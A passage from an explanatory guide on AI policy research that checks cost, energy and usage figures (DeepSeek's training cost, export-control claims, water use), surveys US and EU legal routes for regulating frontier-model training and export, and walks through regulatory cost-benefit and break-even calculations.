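DeepSeek stated that the total left out earlier research and trial runs. The total also left out salaries, and it was based on the price of renting the chips, which is much lower than the price of buying them. If each of the 2,048 chips cost $25,000, buying them would have cost about $51 million.

Commentators compared DeepSeek's $5.6 million with figures from American companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said that $100 million was typical and that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* points out that neither man said what his figure included. Renting 30,000 chips at $3 an hour each for 50 days costs $108 million, so Altman may have meant one training run, or he may have included failed runs and experiments.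 *LLMs4All* (2025), a scholarly review of language models across academic subjects, made the same comparison, setting DeepSeek's figure against an estimated $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4.

GPT-4 came out 21 months before DeepSeek-V3. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months, the trend RAND cited, a training run that cost $100 million at GPT-4's release would have cost about $16 million by the time V3 appeared. V3 cost less than that, but ordinary progress explains much of the gap in cost between the two models.

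Chip-hours for final training runs allow a fairer comparison. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists 2.1 million hours on the faster H100 for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and about 1.4 million for the research model Olmo 3.1. Both models are smaller and newer than V3, so the comparison is imperfect, but DeepSeek's total doesn't look extraordinary beside them. The total also seems plausible because *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from general formulas that training V3 should have taken about 2.5 million chip-hours.

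The misreading stoked panic among investors, according to Creative Strategies. On a Just Security podcast, the researcher and investor Lauren Wagner said journalists had repeatedly asked her whether the United States still needed Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project. That question made sense only if $5.6 million covered everything DeepSeek had spent to reach V3. The investor Gavin Baker, quoted by Fortune (2025), said that a $6 million training run is possible if a lab has already spent hundreds of millions on research.

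Some corrections make the same kind of mistake as the claims they correct. SemiAnalysis, which sells data on AI chips, estimated in *DeepSeek Debates* that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion. Commentators sometimes present this figure as the true cost of the model, but DeepSeek shared the servers with the investment firm High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as training.

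The mistake of treating the cost of a training run as the full cost of developing a model recurred in September 2025. DeepSeek reported that training its reasoning model R1 had cost $294,000, and ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* used the figure to question big technology companies' spending. But DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, and training both cost $5.87 million, 20 times the reported figure. Even that total excludes the cost of research.

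Unit errors can be larger than any of these. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) includes a statement that DeepSeek-V3 took "2,788M" chip-hours, a thousand times too many. Multiplying by $2 per chip-hour would have exposed the error by giving an implausible $5.6 billion. An automated fact-checker caught the mistake but wrongly reported that DeepSeek's paper gave no dollar cost.

### Verdicts on export controls

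Commentators also used DeepSeek to judge American export controls, and advocates on each side made mistakes that helped their case. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) said the controls had "acted as a massive stimulus for innovation" by forcing companies without the best chips to become efficient. But RAND noted that efficiency was improving everywhere. To support its claim, the commentary would have needed an estimate of what Chinese companies would have done without the controls.

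The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, misidentified the chips DeepSeek used. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) claims that DeepSeek's flagship models relied on A100-era chips bought before the controls, or on chips rented abroad. DeepSeek reported using H800s, and according to TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K*, it used A100s only for early experiments with smaller models. Training on an old stockpile would suggest that the controls will work once those chips wear out, whereas training on H800s shows that the first rule had a gap.

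FDD also treats smuggling as proof that the controls "bite". A black market suggests that buyers can't get all the chips they want legally, but the effect on China depends on how many chips get through. If both light and heavy smuggling count as success, no amount of smuggling could show that the controls had failed.

Heim and Huang, two researchers who favour controls, argued more carefully in January 2025 that it was too early to judge them, because Chinese data centres were still running on chips bought before the restrictions. They said the real test would come when owners had to replace those chips or add more. This is reasonable, but advocates could make the same argument indefinitely, so anyone who makes it should say when the controls can be judged.

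Companies also have interests in this debate. American developers, including Anthropic, accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models through illicit distillation. In July 2026 the Trump administration accused Moonshot, a Beijing company, of using covert methods to build its Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Fable, according to Fortune (2026). Beijing calls such claims groundless. *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison by an author at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, replies that the American companies' own figures show little access by the accused developers. Every party would gain if its version were accepted, and outsiders can't see the access records that might settle the dispute.

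### "Open source" and open weights

Commentators often call open-weight models "open source", but a fully open-source release also includes the code and training data. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says that China has gone "all in" on an open-source approach. Its box of definitions explains that most of the models the paper calls open are only open-weight.

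Calling an open-weight model "open source" is sometimes harmless. For example, developers can't recall downloaded copies of either kind. But supporters of open-source software often argue that it is safer because anyone can read the code, and this argument doesn't apply to weights, which nobody can read like a program. Without the training data, a government also can't check whether a developer used copyrighted text or trained the model to favour a political line.

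Luong also says DeepSeek built R1 on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* correctly names V3 as the base. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, which may explain the confusion. A reader who believed Luong could conclude that China's best-known model depended on American weights, and that Washington should stop American companies from publishing them.

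Claims about who uses these models often lack a denominator. AI Productivity's *80% of US AI Startups Now Use Chinese Open-Source Models, Congress Warned* attributes its headline figure to Luong's paper. Gradient Flow's *80% of AI Startups Are Built on Chinese Models* attributes it to partners at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, which mainly sees start-ups seeking investment from it. It also matters whether the 80 percent refers to all start-ups or only those using open models. If a quarter of start-ups used open models, 80 percent of them would be 20 percent of all start-ups.

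### Energy and water

In 2023 John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably "cost" ten times as much as a keyword search. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov et al., 2025) traces how this remark became an estimate of ChatGPT's energy use. An estimate published that October multiplied Google's 2009 figure of 0.3 watt-hours (Wh) per search by ten to get about 3 Wh per exchange. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, but of 100 news articles on ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated the 3 Wh figure or the tenfold comparison, and 75 gave an energy estimate without a caveat or a source.

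Even an accurate energy figure for one query is not enough to estimate total demand. Someone who asks 20 questions a day at 3 Wh each uses 60 Wh, as much as a 10-watt bulb uses in six hours. A billion questions a day would use 3 million kilowatt-hours, which takes a constant supply of 125 megawatts. The total can strain a local grid even if each person's use is trivial. Total demand also includes training, and a single request to an AI agent may set off hundreds of queries.

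People who play down AI's water use make the reverse mistake. Masley, in *The AI water issue is fake*, observes that it looks tiny when divided among hundreds of millions of users. The per-user figure helps a user decide whether to feel guilty about asking a question, but it doesn't help a town decide whether its wells can supply a data centre.

The journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* also badly overstated a local effect. It claimed that a proposed Google data centre in Chile could need over a thousand times as much water as the population of Cerrillos, according to WIRED (2025). After Masley questioned the figure, Hao (2025) found that a government document had labelled the residents' total water use in litres when the correct unit was cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. Dividing the original total by 88,000 residents gives about 0.16 litres per person a day, less than a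 glass of water. The correct unit gives about 159 litres.

Hao's corrected figure is that the data centre could use 1.045 times as much water as the residents do, based on the most that Google could draw. Masley's estimate in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* is 0.22 times. Hao rejects lower figures because there is no agreed way to discount the maximum for a centre that doesn't exist yet, and because operators can ask for larger allowances later. The corrected figure still supports concern about the town's water, but far less strongly than the original did.

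Industry also supplies convenient numbers. The Information quotes a local economic development organisation as saying that Microsoft's complex in Wisconsin needs half as much water as a car wash, but adds that cooling systems that save water often use more electricity. The popular claim that AI could cut global emissions by up to 10 percent comes from two Boston Consulting Group reports, one commissioned by Google, according to Luccioni and colleagues. Neither report showed how projects for individual clients add up to a worldwide total.

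### Old results presented as current

Test scores can mislead even when they are new, and they also become outdated. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the language models tested in 18,574 papers with the best models available at the time, using an index of general capability. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind, about a third more than the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its later Claude Opus 4.5. Most papers didn't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model included in the index, the gap was 3.52 points, so the size of the lag is uncertain.

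They also estimated that 52.5 percent of abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. They chose not to name the papers, but they described how the mistake could spread. For example, researchers might test a small, cheap model without tools and write in their abstract that language models fail at diagnosis. A newspaper then reports that AI can't diagnose patients, and an official who reads it might decide that rules for AI diagnosis can wait.

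Other counts also show that published studies lag behind new models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that, by the second quarter of 2026, the newest model in a medical study was about a year and a half old on average at publication. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) found a typical age of about nine months in 40 publications, but warned that age alone doesn't make a finding wrong. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't rerun any tests on newer models, so they can't say how many conclusions would change. Commentators who assume that a newer model must have overcome an old limit are also guessing.

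### A checking routine

Readers can check most numbers by asking what unit they are in, what they are divided by, when they were true, who measured them, and whether the things compared are alike. These questions apply, for example, to the claim in Luong's March 2026 paper that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 "costs four times less" than OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Customers pay $1.20 per million tokens for Kimi and $4.81 for GPT-5.2. These prices don't measure what the companies spend on running or training the models. Luong explains that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software and that Beijing subsidises access, so a low price is weak evidence of an efficient model.

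The comparison uses price per token, but customers care about the cost of finished work. If Kimi needed twice as many tokens as GPT-5.2 to solve a problem, it would cost half as much instead of a quarter, and at four times as many the saving would disappear. The prices also blend the charges for reading and writing text in a fixed ratio, so a customer with a different mix will pay a different amount.

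The figure dates from January 2026. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 by July and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by September, so a paper written now shouldn't use it to describe the current market.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models from many developers, took the measurements. That is better than relying on the sellers' self-reported scores, which appear elsewhere in Luong's paper.

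The comparison is fairly good, because both models scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability. But two models with the same average score can differ on a particular task, such as finding security flaws, so an analyst studying hacking ability would need a separate test.

After these checks, the claim could read: "In January 2026, Moonshot charged about a quarter as much per token for Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI charged for GPT-5.2, which had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index." The price difference helps explain why a start-up might choose a Chinese model, but it doesn't show that Chinese companies can train models at a quarter of the cost or that export controls have failed.

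## What law do technical researchers lack when they enter policy?

Someone who checks every number in a policy proposal can still miss its legal gaps. Suppose an engineer proposes that AI developers report every training run above 10^26 operations to a federal agency, which could halt any run it considers unsafe. The proposal doesn't name the agency or the law that would give it these powers, and the engineer hasn't considered what a court would do if a developer sued. These gaps would cause trouble sooner than the threshold, which may go out of date as training methods change.

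### Finding a legal power

A US agency can do only what Congress has authorised, and the president has few independent powers over private companies. A technical researcher with a policy proposal must therefore find an existing act that covers it or ask Congress for a new one.

President Biden used an existing act to impose a similar reporting duty. His Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to report to the government on training runs above 10^26 operations, how they protected the weights, and how the models performed in safety tests. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes this as the first working example of a compute threshold.

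The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. One section allows the government to collect information from companies, and officials had mostly used it to survey manufacturers. Whether the section also covered regular reports on AI training was doubtful, but no court ruled on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished the rule. An act of Congress would have been much harder to cancel than the order, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, ending the duty after less than 15 months.

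The power to halt a training run is harder to find, because the power to collect information doesn't include the power to stop work. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models set up a voluntary framework in which developers could offer models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

A compulsory halt probably needs a new act. The closest bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026 for developers that train models above 10^26 operations. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to BillTrack50. That standard is much narrower than "unsafe". A training run that might produce a dangerous model in four months may not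 pose an imminent risk while it is under way, when the engineer wants the agency to act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the bill that month. Bills expire when a Congress ends, so she will have to introduce it again if it doesn't pass by early January.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

A government without a law suited to AI may stretch one written for something else. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, or giving any foreign national access to them. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its customers by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Lutnick allowed some trusted partners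 to regain access on 26 June and lifted the controls four days later, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity.

In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, a Lawfare article, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write that this was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of chips. They note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently called for a government power to block unsafe releases, and that the administration "invoked exactly that authority". But Congress had never created such an authority. Commerce used its power to license exports, and lawyers disagree about whether answering a customer's question counts as an export.

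Under US export rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. If an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled source code in San Francisco, the law treats the code as exported to India. The rule applies only when a company "releases" technology or source code to someone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident.

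In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers a model's weights the clearest case, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. But Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights would mostly affect Anthropic's foreign employees. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that a ban on foreign nationals shuts out most engineers at US labs, and report that up to 70 percent of technical staff at the leading labs are foreign-born. Their argument overstates the ban's effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents.

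A model's answers could also count as technology, which the rules define to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Working code for a cyberattack might qualify. But the June letter covered both models in their entirety, so foreign customers lost access whether they wanted a recipe or attack code.

Access is the weakest basis for export controls. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In 2016, BIS explained that potential access to technology alone doesn't count as a release.

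Commerce could reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program isn't a deemed export, even though a skilled person can work backwards to its source code. How well this comparison holds depends partly on how much of a model's hacking ability someone can copy through distillation and what that costs. Researchers could measure both, and the evidence would help a court decide whether access amounts to release.

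The letter also cited a regulation on military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick had grounds to worry about those agencies, but the regulation is a poor basis for restricting a legal technology company's staff in Canada.

### Making the rule

Most federal agencies make rules through notice and comment. The agency publishes a draft with its legal basis and reasons, takes comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones in the final rule. The process often takes a year or more. It gives technical researchers unusual influence, because a court may strike down a rule if the agency ignored a well-documented objection. A useful comment quotes the sentence it disputes, gives evidence and offers replacement wording.

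The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS's export rules from notice and comment and from most ordinary court review. BIS can issue a rule that binds companies at once, or privately tell one company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to chip exporters, often before announcing wider restrictions, but had never sent one as broad as the letter to Anthropic.

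BIS has a good reason to act quickly when buyers could stockpile chips, but acting quickly also kept the evidence against Anthropic's models out of public view. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a way around the model's safeguards. The company said it had examined the technique and found that it exposed a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyber weapon operable. Both sides had an interest in their own account, and outsiders had no public record to check either against.

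Notice and comment would be far too slow for halting a training run. A better version of the engineer's proposal would use notice and comment to set the reporting duty and the criteria for a halt, then let the agency act at once when a run met those criteria. The statute could limit an emergency halt to, say, 14 days unless the agency published its reasons and gave the developer a hearing. For exports, Mayer Brown similarly suggests that BIS could publish the technical characteristics of the models that concern it, so that developers would know whether theirs were included.

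### What a court would ask

Until 2024, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous act. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what an act means, though they may consider the agency's view.

Suppose an engineer drafts an act covering "models trained with more than 10^26 operations", and the agency decides this includes a smaller model distilled from one of them. A judge, probably one without technical training, would now decide whether the agency is right. Congress could avoid this by defining the term itself or by expressly telling the agency to define it. The second option also lets the agency update the definition, within the limits of a stated purpose. *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of covering only models that are the most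 advanced in at least one field or that materially increase a named risk.

The agency would also have to show that it had considered the evidence. If it chose 10^26 and couldn't explain why it had rejected 10^25, a court could send the rule back as "arbitrary and capricious". The agency's explanation would come largely from its technical staff.

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress before it decides a question of vast economic and political importance. In 2022 the Supreme Court rejected the Environmental Protection Agency's claim that a little-used section of the Clean Air Act let it push power companies from coal to cleaner sources. A halt based on a few general words in the Defense Production Act would be vulnerable for the same reason. The reporting duty would be safer, since filing a report is a small burden for a developer. But the Court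 hasn't set a clear test for when a question is major.

The letter to Anthropic could have led to a ruling on some of these points. Companies can't challenge export decisions under the usual procedures, but they can still argue that an agency acted outside its statute or violated the Constitution. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued to overturn the directive, arguing that it "exceeds every source of statutory authority on which it could conceivably rest", according to War on the Rocks. Legion dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* explains, so the legal question remains open. Lutnick reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again.

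### What the government can make a company say

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and it protects companies too. Courts are fairly lenient about laws that make a company disclose plain facts about a product, but stricter when a law makes it express an opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects such as hate speech, because the companies would have had to take positions on contested questions.

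A duty to report that a run used 2.1 × 10^26 operations and ended in June is easier to defend than a duty to publish an essay on why the model is safe. A reporting duty is also easier to defend if the report goes to the agency in confidence, and the act should protect trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. But outside researchers can't use confidential reports to check whether the threshold still works. Publishing industry-wide totals would give them some of that information.

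Stopping a model can also raise free-speech objections. Legion argued that a model's answers are "informational materials", which US sanctions law bars the president from restricting. Commerce hadn't cited sanctions law, but the argument would matter if a later government relied on that law instead.

### Whether state laws survive

The engineer's act would overlap with California's and New York's laws on frontier models. Federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Congress can write preemption into an act, or courts can infer it, for example when a company can't obey both laws. If the engineer's act didn't mention state law, a developer could probably report to both the federal and California governments without conflict.

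An executive order can't preempt state law by itself. In December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and it cut off some broadband funds to states with "onerous" ones. The Federal Trade Commission later proposed a statement that federal rules preempt laws like Colorado's where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But a legal claim can change policy before a judge decides whether it is correct. Colorado replaced its law in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI.

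Small differences in the wording of a preemption clause decide which state laws survive. A House draft from June, covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on its use or deployment. California requires developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a model. A developer could argue that this regulates development, because the assessments happen before deployment, and California could argue that it regulates deployment. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption would make it harmful on balance.

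The FRONTIER Act originally barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan proposed a federal floor instead, so that more protective state laws would survive, but someone would have to decide what "more protective" means. The July bill gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on it. Utah's failed bill would have allowed 15 days, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. If a state allowed 15 days but covered more kinds of incident, a court would have to choose between comparing the state and federal laws clause by clause and judging each as a whole.

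Companies that operate nationally have good reason to want uniform rules. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports an example that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, gave at a December panel: some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. A federal minimum standard would not solve this problem if states could still add incompatible requirements.

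### Enforcing it

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the US attorney general and participating state attorneys general could seek up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Renting 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each costs $4.8 million a day. If the same penalty applied to ignoring a halt, a company determined to finish its run could accept it as an increase of about 21 percent in chip rental costs. A court order would be a stronger deterrent, because executives who defy one risk jail.

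The proposal's reporting and halting powers also need different staff. If ten developers each began five large runs a year, the agency would receive 50 reports, which a few analysts could read. To halt a run, it would need people who could examine a half-trained model within days and lawyers who could defend the decision in court. According to War on the Rocks, the Anthropic episode resulted from the lack of a trusted process for evaluating the claim that the model was dangerous. Commerce would have needed such a process even if its legal authority had been clear.

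The FRONTIER Act would get some of this expertise from licensed private organisations that assess the largest developers. It would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether those organisations remain independent of the industry. These organisations would help with routine assessments, but a government that relied on them in an emergency would still need its own staff to judge their advice.

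### The European route

The engineer's reporting duty largely exists in the European Union. Under the AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold of 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The act is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive would require each country to pass its own law. Several kinds of document rank below the act, and they differ in legal force.

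| Instrument | Who writes it | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | The Commission proposes it; the European Parliament and member states' ministers adopt it | Binding |
| Delegated act | The Commission, within limits set by the regulation | Binding unless Parliament or the ministers object |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, with comments from companies and others | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show compliance |
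| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Voluntary, but companies that follow it benefit from a presumption that they comply |

The legal instrument the engineer would need depends on the details of the idea. Moving the threshold takes a delegated act, which Parliament and the ministers normally have three months to block, or six if either asks for more time. Instructions for counting operations could go into Commission guidelines or a standard. A new power to stop training would probably require amending the regulation, and the original act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Engineers can contribute most directly to standards, usually by joining a committee through their national standards body.

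The enforcement powers the Commission gained in August 2026 also let its AI Office demand documents and ask for safeguards, and the Commission can order a model's withdrawal. The AI Act's list of these measures doesn't mention halting a training run, so the EU is better placed to keep a dangerous model off the market than to stop a company from building one for its own use.

Penalties also depend on which article applies. Graylin and Rosenwasser give the act's maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, but that limit applies to prohibited uses such as manipulative systems. The limit for providers of general-purpose models is less than half as high.

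### When companies cooperate

If Congress did nothing, the engineer might ask the leading developers to agree not to train models above 10^27 operations until safety tests improve. American antitrust law treats agreements between competitors to limit output as one of the most serious offences, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Wanting to improve safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of professional engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept safety as a reason to suppress competition.

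Companies can still lobby jointly for a law, publish safety research and help develop a shared test. A court would probably judge the test more leniently because it could help customers compare products. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from antitrust liability when they share information about cyber threats, and the June draft would have extended it through fiscal 2035, according to Roll Call. Telling a competitor about a new way to get around safeguards is therefore much safer legally than telling it when the next training run will start. The legal risk of a joint pause would fall if Congress exempted the pause from antitrust law or the government ordered it.

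### When to ask a lawyer

A technical researcher should be able to tell a law from a bill, an executive order or an agency letter, and to find out whether it is still in force. This can be difficult. The Biden administration's 2025 AI Diffusion Rule put model weights under export control. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown says the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. The difference matters because an agency can resume enforcing a rule it has not repealed, but normally has to issue a new one after a repeal. Researchers can check a rule's status in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, which also lists the acts that authorise each rule.

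Technical researchers should also learn to read definitions closely, because a term like "release" or "foreign person" may not have its everyday meaning. An engineer can often see before a lawyer does that a definition fits the technology badly. For instance, a lawyer may not know that a customer can use a model without receiving its weights.

Researchers need a lawyer's advice before they claim in a paper that an agency can do something under existing law, or when a recommendation depends on how a court would read a disputed word. They also need it before they share controlled code with a foreign colleague or attend a meeting where competing companies will discuss limits on training. The question should be specific, because "Is this legal?" will probably get a cautious and unhelpful answer. A lawyer can research a question like "Could Commerce use the Defense Production Act to require reports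 from a company that trains a model but never sells it?" The lawyer's specialism matters too, since an expert on export licences may know little about antitrust.

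## What economics does AI policy research need?

A US agency that has identified legal authority for a major rule usually must also estimate the rule's costs and benefits in a regulatory impact analysis. Agencies have had to produce these analyses since 1993, and the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees the work, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. The European Union and California have their own versions. The arithmetic is mostly simple, but different assumptions can change the conclusion.

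### How an impact analysis works

OMB's instructions to agencies, Circular A-4, date from 2003. The Biden administration revised them in November 2023, but OMB returned to the 2003 version in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

Suppose an agency wants developers to better protect frontier model weights from theft, which would cost $500 million a year. It fears a thief could use a stolen model for a cyberattack that does $500 billion of damage.

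The analyst first has to explain why companies won't solve the problem themselves. Dudley (2023), in *OMB Guidance Needs More Humility*, defends this step because not every problem needs a government solution. An AI developer bears only part of the damage from an attack, and economists call the part that falls on outsiders an externality. If an attack has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would cost the developer $10 billion, the developer's expected loss (the probability times the damage) is $100 million a year. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a standard result, the Gordon–Loeb model, in which the best level of security spending is at most about 37 percent of the expected loss, so the developer would spend no more than $37 million. But the expected loss to everyone is $5 billion a year, which could justify spending up to $1.85 billion.

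The next step is to set the baseline, which is what would happen without the rule. If developers would have spent $200 million of the $500 million anyway, the rule costs $300 million. Its benefits are also smaller, because the protection developers would have bought anyway would prevent some thefts.

The analyst then compares alternatives. Suppose the $500 million rule prevents $750 million of expected damage a year, while a stricter one costs $900 million and prevents $1 billion. Both are worth more than they cost, but the stricter rule costs $400 million more and prevents only $250 million more damage, so the first is better.

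Costs are what people give up, such as engineers' time or chips they could have used for something else. A fine paid to the government is a transfer, which moves money from one group to another without using anything up. The main benefit here is the fall in the probability of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do.

Discounting reduces the value of costs and benefits that come later. Damage of $500 billion in ten years counts as $254 billion today at a discount rate of 7 percent a year, or $372 billion at 3 percent, the two rates in the 2003 circular. The 2023 version used 2 percent, which gives $410 billion. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*, which criticises the return to the old rates, says experts widely back 2 percent. But OMB had asked nine experts to review the 2023 draft, and one of them recalls in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised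 Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most of them thought its changes to the discount rate were ill-advised.

An analyst can also pick the wrong rate by accident. OMB publishes a separate list of discount rates for decisions such as whether to lease or buy a building, and OMB (2026) warns that these rates don't apply to regulatory analysis.

Finally, the analyst shows how the result changes when the uncertain numbers change.

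### The break-even calculation

Nobody knows how much the rule on weights would reduce the chance of an attack. An analyst can instead work out how much it would have to:

yearly cost ÷ damage = $500 million ÷ $500 billion = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points

The rule pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of the attack by at least 0.1 percentage points, for example from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. Changing one assumption at a time gives different answers:

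| Assumption | Reduction needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Original case | 0.1 |
| The rule costs $1.5 billion a year | 0.3 |
| The attack does $50 billion of damage | 1 |
| The attack does $5 trillion of damage | 0.01 |
| The rule also prevents $200 million a year of smaller losses | 0.06 |
| Each year's spending prevents an attack 50 years later, discounted at 3% | 0.44 |
| The same, discounted at 7% | 2.9 |

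Researchers still have to compare the answer with the current risk. If the attack has a 1 percent chance each year, the original rule must remove a tenth of that risk to break even, and security specialists can say whether that is realistic. If the chance is 0.05 percent, even a rule that eliminated the risk would cost more than it was worth.

A rule that breaks even can also be more expensive than the best option. If the chance is 0.2 percent and the rule halves it, the rule prevents $500 million of expected damage, which equals its cost. But the expected loss without the rule is $1 billion, so under the Gordon–Loeb result the best level of spending is at most $370 million, and a cheaper rule would be better.

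### Rare, very large harms

Analysts can usually check a road-safety rule against accident records, but they could not check a rule that cuts the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.9 percent this way. Such a rule lowers the expected number of catastrophes in a century from 1 to 0.9, a difference too small to detect in the records.

Expected losses are also hard to estimate because they depend on how quickly the probability of an attack falls as its damage grows. Suppose an attack that does $500 billion of damage has a 1 percent chance each year, and each tenfold increase in damage makes an attack five times less likely. The expected annual losses from attacks of $500 billion, $5 trillion and $50 trillion are then $5 billion, $10 billion and $20 billion. Each larger attack adds more than the one before, so the total depends mainly on the largest attack the analyst includes. If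 each tenfold increase instead made an attack 20 times less likely, the losses would be $5 billion, $2.5 billion and $1.25 billion, and the largest attacks would matter least, but nobody has enough data to choose between the two rates.

An advocate can therefore justify almost any rule by assuming a large enough harm. An opponent can justify rejecting it by claiming that it slightly raises the chance of some other disaster, such as a hostile government taking the lead in AI.

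*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much society should pay to avoid human extinction from AI, using a model of a planner who weighs that risk against the growth advanced AI might bring. In the baseline case, AI raises economic growth to 30 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent. The planner is moderately averse to risk, valuing an extra dollar about 2.8 times as much when people have half the income. Even with a risk estimate as low as that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and well-known sceptic, this planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger. The paper concludes that current spending on AI safety, which is close to zero as a share of the economy, is far too low.

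American consumers spend roughly $20 trillion a year, so 10 percent would be about $2 trillion. But the model compares a risky future with one in which the payment makes the good outcome certain, so it estimates the value of eliminating the risk, not how much the next billion dollars would reduce it. To recommend a budget, a researcher also needs evidence on what safety research and regulation achieve. The result supports spending more than a token amount, provided that some of the money reduces the risk.

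### What would the EU's AI Act cost?

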